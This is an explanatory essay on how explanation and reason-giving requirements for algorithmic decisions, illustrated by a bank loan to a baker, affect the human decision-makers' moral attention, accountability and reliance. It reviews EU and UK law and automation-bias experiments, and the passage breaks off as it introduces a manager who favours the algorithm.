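# Explanation requirements for algorithmic decisions and the moral engagement of the people who decide

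## What is required, of whom, and how its effect is measured

Banks, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use algorithms to recommend decisions to the people who make them. Explanation requirements are rules and design features meant to keep those people thinking. Some require a system explanation, which is an account of why the algorithm produced its output. Others require stated reasons, which are the decision-maker's justification for their own decision. The hope is that people who must read or write an explanation will notice more and treat the decision as theirs, but there is also a worry that a plausible explanation leads people to trust a system they ought to question.

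For example, a woman might ask a bank for a loan to expand her bakery. An algorithm scores her application and recommends refusal. A loan officer sees the recommendation and makes the final decision. An eighteen-month gap in her employment record, due to maternity leave, lowered her score. The officer could find this out by opening her file, but he has thirty other applications to review that day.

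### Who explains, when, and to whom

The bank could have the system list the factors that counted most against the applicant. If the officer sees the list before he decides, he may wonder about the gap in her employment, open the file and grant the loan. If the bank sends the list to the applicant after a refusal, she has something to contest, and European and British law contain duties of this general sort. That list comes too late to inform the officer's decision, although he may look harder in the first place if he knows that applicants will read it. The bank could also send the lists to his superior, who would see hundreds of them and be better placed to notice that the bank keeps refusing women loans because of employment gaps.

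The bank could also ask the officer for reasons. If he writes them after seeing the algorithm's recommendation, he may simply build a case for it. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), an experiment on AI writing suggestions, one group of students had to accept or reject each suggestion after seeing it and briefly justify the choice in writing. The bank must also decide whether to ask for reasons every time or only for overrides, which are decisions that depart from the algorithm's recommendation. Asking only for overrides saves work but leaves the reasons for agreement undocumented. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends documenting reasons for agreement as well as disagreement. It also lists a separate safeguard, an independent judgement made before the recommendation appears.

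"Independent judgement" can mean two different things that are often confused. In deciding first, the officer records his answer, without reasons, before he sees the algorithm's output. He only has to click "refuse", perhaps on a hunch, and the record later shows whether he changed his mind. In pre-recommendation reasoning, he also states his reasons before seeing the output, for example that the bakery has had steady takings for three years and that the gap was maternity leave. This leaves a record of what he considered. Evidence that deciding first improves decisions is not evidence that pre-recommendation reasoning does, because deciding first doesn't require the officer to put his reasons into words.

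Researchers also use deciding first to measure the effect of advice, which complicates the evidence. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a sequential procedure, in which people answer, see the advice and answer again, from a concurrent one, in which they see the advice from the start. The sequential procedure lets a researcher see what the advice changed. It is also the usual choice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found a two-step or multi-step procedure in 20 of them. But deciding first is itself a form of cognitive forcing, an interface feature that makes people think before they can accept advice. An experiment that tests explanations this way therefore makes every participant stop and think, including those who get no explanation. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people may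 anchor on their first guess, and that many real workplaces have no independent first decision. Results from such experiments may not carry over to a bank where the officer sees the score as soon as they open the case.

| What the bank could require | Who gives an account | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of factors on the officer's screen | System | With the output, before the officer decides | Officer |
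| List of factors in the refusal letter | System | After the decision | Applicant |
| Deciding first | Nobody; the officer records a bare answer | Before the output | Nobody, unless a superior checks the log |
| Pre-recommendation reasoning | Officer | Before the output | Superior, or nobody |
| Reasons for every decision | Officer | After the output | Superior or applicant |
| Reasons for overrides only | Officer | After the output | Usually a superior |

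### Moral attention

Moral attention means noticing that a decision affects people in ways that matter morally, such as by treating them unfairly or harming them, and weighing this. The officer shows it if he realises that the score penalises the applicant for having had a child and takes that into account, whatever he then decides. A correct decision is weak evidence of moral attention, since he could reverse the refusal without any, just by spotting a mistyped income figure.

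Questionnaires exist for related concepts. *The psychometric properties of instruments measuring ethical sensitivity in nursing* covers scales for ethical sensitivity. Under one definition in that paper, ethical sensitivity is what lets professionals recognise, interpret and respond appropriately to the concerns of the people they serve. Most of these scales rely on self-report. *Moral sensitivity in business* used short fictional cases and a moral attentiveness scale, on which respondents rate twelve statements from 1 to 7, such as "I regularly think about the ethical implications of my decisions". Such a score describes someone's everyday habits. It would not show whether the officer noticed anything about the bakery loan, and respondents may well rate themselves too favourably.

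A more direct sign of moral attention is whether people choose to look at fairness information, such as the algorithm's approval rates for men and women. A researcher can put this information behind a button and record who presses it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of mechanism for fact-checking, letting participants click on boxes to reveal the documents underlying an AI system's verdict. Those clicks concern the truth of a claim, so they come closer to measuring diligence than moral attention, but the same design works with fairness data. If the officer doesn't press the button, it is hard to know why. He may be in a hurry, or he may be practising wilful ignorance, which is avoiding available information because it would make a self-serving choice harder to justify. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs a comparison in which the officer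 gains nothing by not knowing.

Researchers can also plant discriminatory recommendations and count how often people override them. They also need to count how often people override harmless recommendations, because an officer who rejects nearly everything the algorithm recommends will reject the unfair recommendations too.

Written rationales give some evidence of what the person considered, and coders can search them for mentions of unfairness or harm. But writers know that someone will read them and may write what they think the reader wants. Also, if the experiment tests the effect of having to write reasons, the comparison group has written nothing to code. Time spent is the easiest measure to log but probably the least informative, because an officer with an explanation on his screen has more to read and will take longer even if he doesn't deliberate.

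### Accountability and felt responsibility

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's decision to someone who can reward or punish. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) treats it as a state of mind, which may not match the written rules. If a bank collects written reasons from an officer who is sure that nobody reads them, he has a duty to explain but is not accountable in this sense. An officer who expects a review is accountable even if the review never takes place.

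In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers break accountability down by asking who must answer to whom for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. The "for what" is important here. Under process accountability the bank judges the officer on how he examined the file, and under outcome accountability on whether his borrowers repay. Stated reasons belong mainly to process accountability, and Tetlock and Mellers report the objection that this form can become a bureaucratic ritual in which people put their effort into looking rigorous. Hall and colleagues also consider whether a person knows about the duty to answer before deciding or learns of it only afterwards, and whether the person knows what the audience would like to hear.

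Accountability is difficult to measure by questionnaire. The scale that Hall and colleagues describe as apparently the most common has eight items, including "In the grand scheme of things, my efforts at work are very important". By their count, only one of the eight refers directly to having to answer for anything, and they conclude that the scale primarily measures felt responsibility. Experimenters often avoid this problem by creating accountability themselves, for instance by telling half the participants to expect an interview about their choices.

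Felt responsibility is how far a person regards a decision and its results as their own. The officer can feel responsible for the bakery loan even if nobody will ever ask him about it. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, measured felt responsibility in people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. After a crash, participants rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale, then rated matching statements about the system and its developer. They also answered items on whether they had caused the crash, whether they could have foreseen it and how far they were to blame.

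The matching statements help to identify responsibility displacement, which means treating the algorithm or institution as responsible for one's own decision. If the officer's rating of himself falls while his rating of the system rises, displacement is a reasonable interpretation. If only his own rating falls, he feels less responsible but has not clearly shifted the responsibility elsewhere. These ratings also do not establish who is actually responsible. Faas and colleagues cite two conditions that moral responsibility typically requires, a causal link to the outcome and sufficient understanding of the situation, and a person may misjudge either.

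### Trust, automation bias and reliance

Schoeffer and colleagues define reliance as a behaviour, adhering to or overriding an algorithm's recommendations, and trust as an attitude towards the system as a whole. Neither guarantees the other. For example, an officer who has only two minutes per case may follow a score he distrusts.

Overtrust means believing a system is more reliable or fairer than it is. To detect it, a researcher has to compare the belief with the facts, because a system may deserve a high rating on a trust questionnaire. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes good reliance as calibrated, meaning that trust matches the automation's actual reliability in the situation at hand. If an officer thinks the algorithm is right in 95 cases out of 100 and it is right in 80, he overtrusts it by 15 percentage points. The same comparison works for fairness,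 provided someone has measured how the algorithm treats different groups.

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information. Following a wrong recommendation is consistent with automation bias but does not prove it, because an officer may have read the whole file and still got a hard case wrong. Stronger evidence combines the decision with a record of the search, showing that the officer opened fewer documents when a recommendation was on the screen and missed information in the ones he left unopened.

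Overreliance is following an algorithm's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) call these detrimental adherence and detrimental overriding. They call following a right output correct adherence and rejecting a wrong one corrective overriding. Many experiments nonetheless report accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. Raees and Papangelis found it in 16 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Their catalogue of measures also includes trust, confidence and mental demand, but nothing on moral attention or felt responsibility. This gap is not very surprising, because they selected studies of reliance.

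### Why accuracy alone can hide the effect

Suppose the bank tests its algorithm on 100 yes-or-no loan cases with known right answers. The algorithm is right in 80. The officer follows it in 76 of those 80, and also in 15 of the 20 where it is wrong. He overrides it in the other 5 wrong cases, which gives the right answer because there are only two options, so he makes 76 + 5 = 81 correct decisions. The bank then adds a system explanation, and he becomes more willing to follow the algorithm both when it is right and when it is wrong.

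| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed (of 80) | 76 | 79 |
| Right outputs overridden | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong outputs followed (of 20) | 15 | 18 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 5 | 2 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 81 | 81 |
| Overreliance | 75% | 90% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 1.25% |

With the explanation, the officer catches two of the algorithm's twenty errors instead of five, but he also makes three fewer mistakes of his own. His overall accuracy is unchanged, so an experimenter who recorded only accuracy would report that the explanation did nothing.

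The arithmetic behind this is general. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the algorithm is right, *a* the share of right outputs that the person follows, and *b* the share of wrong outputs that the person overrides. Then

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

Here *a* rises from 95% to 98.75%, adding 0.8 × 3.75 = 3 percentage points to accuracy, while *b* falls from 25% to 10%, subtracting 0.2 × 15 = 3. With *p* at 80%, a one-point gain in *a* offsets a four-point loss in *b*. With an algorithm that is right 95% of the time, it offsets a nineteen-point loss. So the more accurate the algorithm is, the more of its errors a person can stop catching before the change shows in the accuracy figure.

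Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. The three extra wrong outputs the officer now follows might all be refusals of women who took maternity leave, while the three mistakes he no longer makes might have been spread randomly among applicants. The total would still be 81, but women who took maternity leave would be worse off.

Overreliance is no better as a lone measure. An officer who overrode every recommendation would have an overreliance of zero but get only 20 cases right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore asks testers to measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. The overall agreement rate is not enough either. It rises from 91% to 97% in the example, but the rise alone does not show whether people agreed with more right outputs or more wrong ones.

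Even the 75% depends on the definition used, which counts every wrong output the officer followed, including cases in which he would have given the same wrong answer unaided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance cannot be inferred when the person's first answer already matches the advice. Raees and Papangelis give a stricter formula: the number of correct first answers that people changed to incorrect ones because of the advice, divided by the number of cases in which their first answer differed from the advice.

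To apply the stricter formula, suppose the officer had decided first, without an explanation. He disagreed with ten of the wrong outputs but then accepted five of them, and he disagreed with ten of the right outputs but then accepted six. His final decisions are the same as in the table's first column, with 81 correct, but overreliance by the stricter formula is 5 out of 20, or 25%. Both figures are correct, but a comparison between two studies that use different formulas would mean little. Where people see the advice from the start, they give no first answer, so the stricter formula cannot be used. Researchers can then estimate the influence of the advice only by comparing a group that has the algorithm with a group that does not.

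## What European and British law requires to be explained

Most explanation duties in European and British law protect the person affected by a decision. If a bank refuses a baker a loan, she may have a right to learn how the algorithm scored her, but the loan officer has no duty to read that explanation or record why he agreed with the score. The law addresses the officer's reasoning mainly through oversight duties, which require organisations to put a competent person in charge of the system and give that person the means to overrule it.

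### The applicant's rights under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22, as the law firm Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* summarises it, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, put their own point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone who asks must also receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.

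The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a bank could have an officer sign every refusal and then say that a human decided. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) narrowed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and SCHUFA would not tell her how it had weighted her data. It argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that a poor score "leads, in almost all cases, to the refusal" of the loan. On SCHUFA's reading, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from either company, because the bank did not know the formula and SCHUFA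 would have had no duty to explain it.

How often a lender follows a score is only a rough guide to whether a human contributed anything, because a careful officer using an accurate algorithm will also agree with it nearly all the time. The Court did not say how often a lender must depart from a score to avoid drawing strongly on it.

In 2025 the Court ruled on what the organisation must tell the applicant. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that an Austrian customer was refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month because the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The CJEU held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because a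 formula is not an intelligible explanation, but it might be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. A company that thinks the information includes a trade secret must turn to an authority or court. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the authority or court then balances the interests on each side.

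Such an explanation might show the baker that she would have got the loan without the gap in her employment record, and she could reply that she was on maternity leave. However, she receives it only after the refusal, and only if she asks. Her right also depends on how much the officer did. If he studies her file and reaches his own view, the decision is no longer solely automated, and she may lose her claim to an explanation of the score.

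### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, divides duties between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it. Its Annex III lists systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, so the bank would be the deployer of a high-risk system.

In the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks to fundamental rights and, "when appropriate", how the system performs for particular groups. From the group performance information, the bank could learn that its algorithm underrates women who have taken maternity leave. But this information describes the system in general, and the bank would still have to pass it on to the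 officer. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's capacity to explain its scores, but Article 13 does not require the system to explain every score.

Article 14 comes closest to regulating how the officer thinks. The provider must supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. The form must also help them keep in mind a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Article calls automation bias. The term here covers overreliance from any cause, not only letting a cue replace one's own search for information.

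Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming it, including how hard the awareness requirement will be to enforce. A regulator can check whether the manual contains a warning and whether the officer has attended a course, but will find it much harder to check whether he had the warning in mind when he reached his twenty-eighth file of the day. The Article also requires only that the provider make awareness possible, not that the officer be aware.

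Article 26 requires the bank itself to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses such a system in decisions about them. The bank is otherwise free to organise the work. The Article sets no maximum caseload, although one could argue that an officer with two minutes per file lacks the "necessary support".

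Under Article 86, a person who considers that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the deployer must have taken it on the basis of the system's output. It need not be solely automated, so the baker would have this right even if the officer had thought hard about her case. This is also the EU duty most likely to involve the officer, since the bank cannot easily describe the main elements of his decision without knowing what he considered. However, the right will probably have limited practical effect, according to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, because it covers only high-risk systems and is overshadowed by the GDPR. Article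 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right.

### Which of these duties apply in December 2026

Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July EU lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, they will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

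It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It is in a chapter that the July amendments did not postpone, so on its wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission's timeline does not mention it, though an unofficial guide to the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, gives the August date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and lawmakers did postpone the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that no system qualifies until December 2027. It could also point to the amended transitional rules in the European Union regulation, under which the Act binds operators of high-risk systems already on the market only if the design changes significantly after the postponed date. (Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.) The baker could answer that the lawmakers listed what they were postponing and left Article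 86 out. Her argument is reasonable, but the transitional rules seem to favour the bank.

One duty concerning the officer's competence does apply, under Article 4. It originally required organisations to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, roughly the knowledge needed to use AI systems sensibly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the July amendments reduced this to a duty to support the development of AI literacy, without having to guarantee any particular level.

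| EU provision | Who owes what to whom | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Organisation behind an automated decision owes the person affected information about its logic | Applies |
| GDPR Article 22 | Same organisation owes the person affected human intervention and a chance to contest, where the contract or consent exception allows the decision | Applies |
| AI Act Article 4 | Providers and deployers must support their staff's AI literacy | Applies in weakened form |
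| AI Act Article 13 | Provider owes the deployer an interpretable system and instructions | From December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| AI Act Article 14 | Provider must enable overseers to understand and overrule the system | From December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| AI Act Article 26 | Deployer must assign competent overseers and inform the people affected | From December 2027 for Annex III systems |
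| AI Act Article 86 | Deployer owes the person affected an explanation of the system's role and the decision | In force on its wording, but of uncertain effect until December 2027 |

### Meaningful human involvement in British law

After leaving the EU, Britain kept the GDPR in its own law as the UK GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that law with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026.

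Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Article 22B restricts significant, solely automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. With most other data, organisations may now automate significant decisions if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C. These require organisations to give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

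The statute itself doesn't define "meaningful". An officer who accepts every recommendation within seconds, without opening a file, would be hard to describe as meaningfully involved. One who opens the file, has the authority to reverse the recommendation and sometimes does so would easily qualify. Article 22A does not settle whether it is enough for an officer to read the list of factors behind the baker's score, find it plausible and agree without checking any of it.

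The test also classifies decisions without requiring anyone to think about them. The bank may refuse the loan without the officer's meaningful involvement if it offers the Article 22C safeguards, which do not apply when he is meaningfully involved. The bank therefore has a reason to claim that he was meaningfully involved, and the baker would struggle to dispute this because she cannot see how long he spent on her file. SCHUFA would help her in an EU country. British courts may consider it but do not have to follow it, because the CJEU decided the case after Britain had left the EU.

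### The duty to inquire

British public bodies also have a common-law duty that does concern the decision-maker's own thinking. It is called the Tameside duty, after a 1976 case in which the education secretary tried to stop Tameside council from abandoning its plans for comprehensive schools. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information to answer it. The duty would bind a council officer who uses a risk score to help decide whether a family gets housing, but it does not bind a private bank.

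There is a good argument that the duty to take reasonable steps covers AI advice. The score is only worth following if the system works well for families like this one, and the officer cannot tell that from the number alone. She would need to know roughly what data the system uses, how often it is wrong and what it leaves out. If she knows none of this, she cannot judge how much weight to give the score, and following it anyway looks like a failure to take reasonable steps. The same reasoning would require her to look for relevant facts the system leaves out, such as the family's landlord having just served notice.

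The courts, however, apply the duty leniently. The public body decides how much to inquire, and a judge intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiries sufficient. Officials rely on engineers and doctors without redoing their work, and a council could likewise say that it tested the system before introducing it. That is a fair reply about the system's general accuracy, but earlier testing could not have revealed the landlord's notice.

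A 2020 Court of Appeal ruling, *Bridges*, gives the argument some support, although it rested on the separate duty of public bodies to have due regard to equality. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition without establishing whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential. The court accepted that this was commercially understandable but held that the force still had to satisfy itself about bias. That duty fell on the force as an institution, whereas Tameside could extend to what the individual official knew when she decided.

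### Recording reasons and judging first

None of the GDPR, UK GDPR and AI Act provisions above requires the officer to record his reasons or to judge the case before he sees the output. The closest is a rule in Article 14 of the AI Act for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But they start from the match, so they are checking a result rather than judging the case before seeing it. EU or national law can also waive the rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 26 requires each use of facial recognition on recorded footage to be documented in the police file, but it does not require officers to explain why they believed the result.

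Duties to give reasons are common elsewhere in the law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's administration to give reasons for its decisions, and many countries have similar rules for their own authorities. Britain has no general duty to give reasons at common law, though particular statutes often impose one and fairness sometimes requires it. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, is more specific. When a delivery app suspends a rider's account, it must give the rider written reasons, even if an algorithm only supported the decision. Under all these duties, the person writing the reasons may already have seen the algorithm's output. Some public bodies have their own rules, which require staff to give reasons only when they override the algorithm.

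### Are the duties worth having?

The main argument for explaining decisions to the people affected is that they cannot challenge the decisions without an explanation. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers, plan around their rules and hold them to account for mistakes. One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. Vredenburgh argues that people need this protection most when dealing with institutions they cannot realistically avoid, and that explanations in those cases are worth the burden of providing them.

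She also separates causal explanations, which describe what produced a decision, from normative ones, which give the reasons in its favour, and argues for a right to both. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling mostly secures the causal kind. It would help the baker discover that the gap lowered her score, but it would not require the bank to justify counting maternity leave against her.

Supporters also hope that explanation duties will discipline the people who decide. The European consumer organisation BEUC warns in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without explanations, deployers may escape adequate scrutiny. But applicants' questions can discipline the officer only if they reach him. Article 86 puts the duty on the bank, so a customer-service team could answer every request from a template without the officer hearing of it.

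Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes the best-known case against oversight duties. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded that people cannot do what the policies require. In the research he reviews, people are poor at telling when an algorithm is wrong, and explanations do not reliably help. Experiments on biased models have since examined this problem directly. Green also makes a political objection that the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, and that when a system causes harm, the front-line worker can be blamed instead of the people who chose it. He proposes that an agency justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works, then submit both to democratic review before adoption.

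Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, agrees that oversight policies often fail to prevent harm but puts more weight on working relationships. She argues that a score that looks certain may discourage professionals from asking colleagues for advice, and so reduce the discussions that maintain the expertise oversight needs. Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the AI Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider has little control over how many files the bank gives the officer or whether anyone there minds when he overrides the system.

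Green's critique is a stronger objection to Article 14 than to Article 86, because Article 14 depends on the officer noticing when the algorithm is wrong. A right to an explanation depends less on human judgement. The baker only has to recognise a mistake about her own life, and she knows why she was away from work for eighteen months. But her complaint will then go to another bank employee, who may have the same score on the screen and just as many files waiting.

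## Making people answerable for decisions taken with automated aids

The employee who handles the baker's complaint might examine her file more carefully if he expected to defend his answer to someone. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1980s, and in the 1990s a group working with NASA tested it on people who use automated aids. Accountability reduced errors among students in a laboratory, but telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference.

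### Missed events and wrong instructions

In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), students performed a simulated flight task on a screen divided into four parts. In one, they used a joystick to keep their aircraft lined up with a moving circle. In another, they followed their position on a map and pressed a button whenever they passed a waypoint. The third had gauges, and they had to respond when a reading entered a red zone. The fourth displayed messages from an automated monitoring aid, with alerts about these events and instructions for what to do.

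The aid sometimes failed. A student made an omission error by doing nothing when a gauge entered the red zone without an announcement, and a commission error by pressing the button when the aid wrongly announced that a gauge was red. The loan officer makes something like a commission error when he refuses the baker on the algorithm's recommendation although her file contradicts it.

These errors are common when nobody has to answer for them. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a related experiment with 80 students and no accountability groups. Half of the students had the aid, which overlooked six of 100 events and gave six wrong instructions. They knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. On average they still missed 2.44 of the six events the aid overlooked, while students with no aid missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average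 of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They still did better overall than students without it, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, because the aid was usually right.

Overtrust does not explain these results well. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students with the aid estimated on average that it announced about 81%, so they followed it despite underrating it. Those who agreed more strongly that it let them "off-load responsibility" also followed more wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. The students answered that question after the task, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves, but the correlation is still a reason to think accountability might help.

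### Answerable for accuracy or for speed

In the 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told four groups of students that they would have to justify their performance. One group was answerable for overall performance, another for the accuracy of responses, a third for response times and a fourth for tracking with the joystick. A comparison group was not answerable for anything. Students answerable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Being answerable for response times or tracking did not reduce these errors.

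This is probably because checking takes time. A student who sees a message about a red gauge can press the button at once or look at the gauge first. Looking helps him if he will have to defend his accuracy, but it counts against him if he will have to defend his response times, and then the easiest way to do well is to obey the aid. Accountability seems to have moved the students' effort towards whatever they expected to discuss, which is why the "for what" in Tetlock and Mellers' breakdown matters so much. A bank that reviews its officer on how many files he closes in a day also holds him accountable, but he can close the most files by accepting the score.

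Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attribute omissions to lapses in vigilance, and commissions partly to a failure to consider other information and partly to a belief that the aid has better judgement. Accountability could plausibly help with inattention. It would less obviously help with the belief, because an officer who sincerely thinks the algorithm is more reliable than he is can give that as his reason when his manager asks.

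Ordering people to check seems to reduce errors less than holding them accountable does. In another experiment in Skitka's report, with 144 students, errors did not fall significantly when students were told they must verify every message, when the word "Verify" appeared beside each message, or when a second crew member was added. Training about omission and commission errors reduced commissions to 2.59 out of six, against 3.84 with ordinary training, but had no effect on omissions. No group was told to expect a review, so the comparison with accountability is indirect.

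The students' task was also much easier to check than a loan application. They could settle any doubt by looking at a gauge that was never wrong, whereas the officer may read the baker's file and still not know whether she will repay. The experiment counted button presses, which gives some evidence that accountable people search more. Moral attention requires that searching, but the students' task raised no question of fairness, so the experiment did not test whether accountable people are more likely to notice unfairness.

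### Pilots who already felt accountable

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots in simulated flights with opportunities for both types of error. What the researchers told the pilots they would answer for had no significant effect on performance. The researchers then compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

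This second result came from a post hoc analysis, and nobody randomly assigned pilots to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, so making a careless pilot feel accountable might not make him check. The announcement may also have added little to the accountability pilots already felt, since they answer to an airline and a regulator. A memo about accountability might likewise have little effect on the loan officer if he has read several before.

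The students and the pilots may have differed less than the two papers suggest. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) summarises a student experiment and a pilot experiment together, and reports both results in terms of participants who saw themselves as accountable. This fits Hall and colleagues' view of accountability as a state of mind.

In the 1998 experiment, more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, so the bank cannot assume that its senior officers are less prone to them. Pilots also tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. An officer who writes his reasons after the decision could likewise record, in good faith, a check he never made.

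### When accountability improves thinking

Wider research on accountability makes the mixed results less surprising. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed it in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also want accuracy, be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about how the decision was reached than how it turned out.

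It matters when people learn that they will have to justify a decision, because they interpret evidence as they receive it. In a 1983 experiment, Tetlock gave people the evidence in a murder case in different orders, and those who read the incriminating evidence first were more inclined to think the defendant guilty. The order had no effect on people who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict, but it still affected those who found out only afterwards. An algorithm's score is often the first thing an officer sees in a file, so it may affect how he interprets the rest.

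The audience's view matters because an accountable person wants a defensible answer. If he does not know what his audience thinks, he has to imagine objections from several directions, some of which may turn out to be good. Knowing the audience's view means he can skip this work and give the answer it wants. Lerner and Tetlock treat this kind of conformity as one of the main ways in which accountability fails. In another of Tetlock's early experiments, people who had to justify their political opinions to someone whose politics they knew shifted their opinions towards that person's. Those who did not know the person's politics thought about the issues in more complex ways.

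Working professionals conform too. *Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 experiment with staff from several advertising agencies, simulated a meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead participants to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

The other failure is defending a choice already made, which psychologists call defensive bolstering. Admitting a mistake is embarrassing, so people look for reasons why they were right. In 1989, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger found that accountable people who listed their thoughts after stating an attitude gave more one-sided thoughts than people who listed theirs first. Requiring reasons can therefore produce a longer and more confident justification without any reconsideration.

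Even when accountability makes people think harder, they do not always decide better. In a later review, Lerner (2003) again asks when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes matters worse. Extra effort does not supply knowledge a person lacks, and accountable people sometimes give weight to irrelevant details because they try to consider everything. For example, an officer who studies the baker's file for twenty minutes might still be swayed by the quality of her cake photographs.

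The preference for judging process over outcome is also open to dispute. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that favour process accountability but points to gaps in that research. Most laboratory sessions, for example, are too short for people to learn from their results. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, forecasters judged on their accuracy did better than those judged on their reasoning, and the gap grew over time, though those judged on their reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge. Outcome accountability therefore seems most useful where people get regular and accurate feedback, as forecasters do.

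Lenders get much less complete feedback. The bank finds out if the officer grants the baker a loan and she defaults, but it never finds out if he refuses her and she would have repaid. An officer judged only on defaults can improve his record by refusing more people, including people the algorithm underrates.

### The officer whose employer favours the algorithm

Suppose the bank announces that a manager will review some of the officer's decisions every month and ask him to justify them. Everyone knows that this manager persuaded the bank to buy the algorithm.

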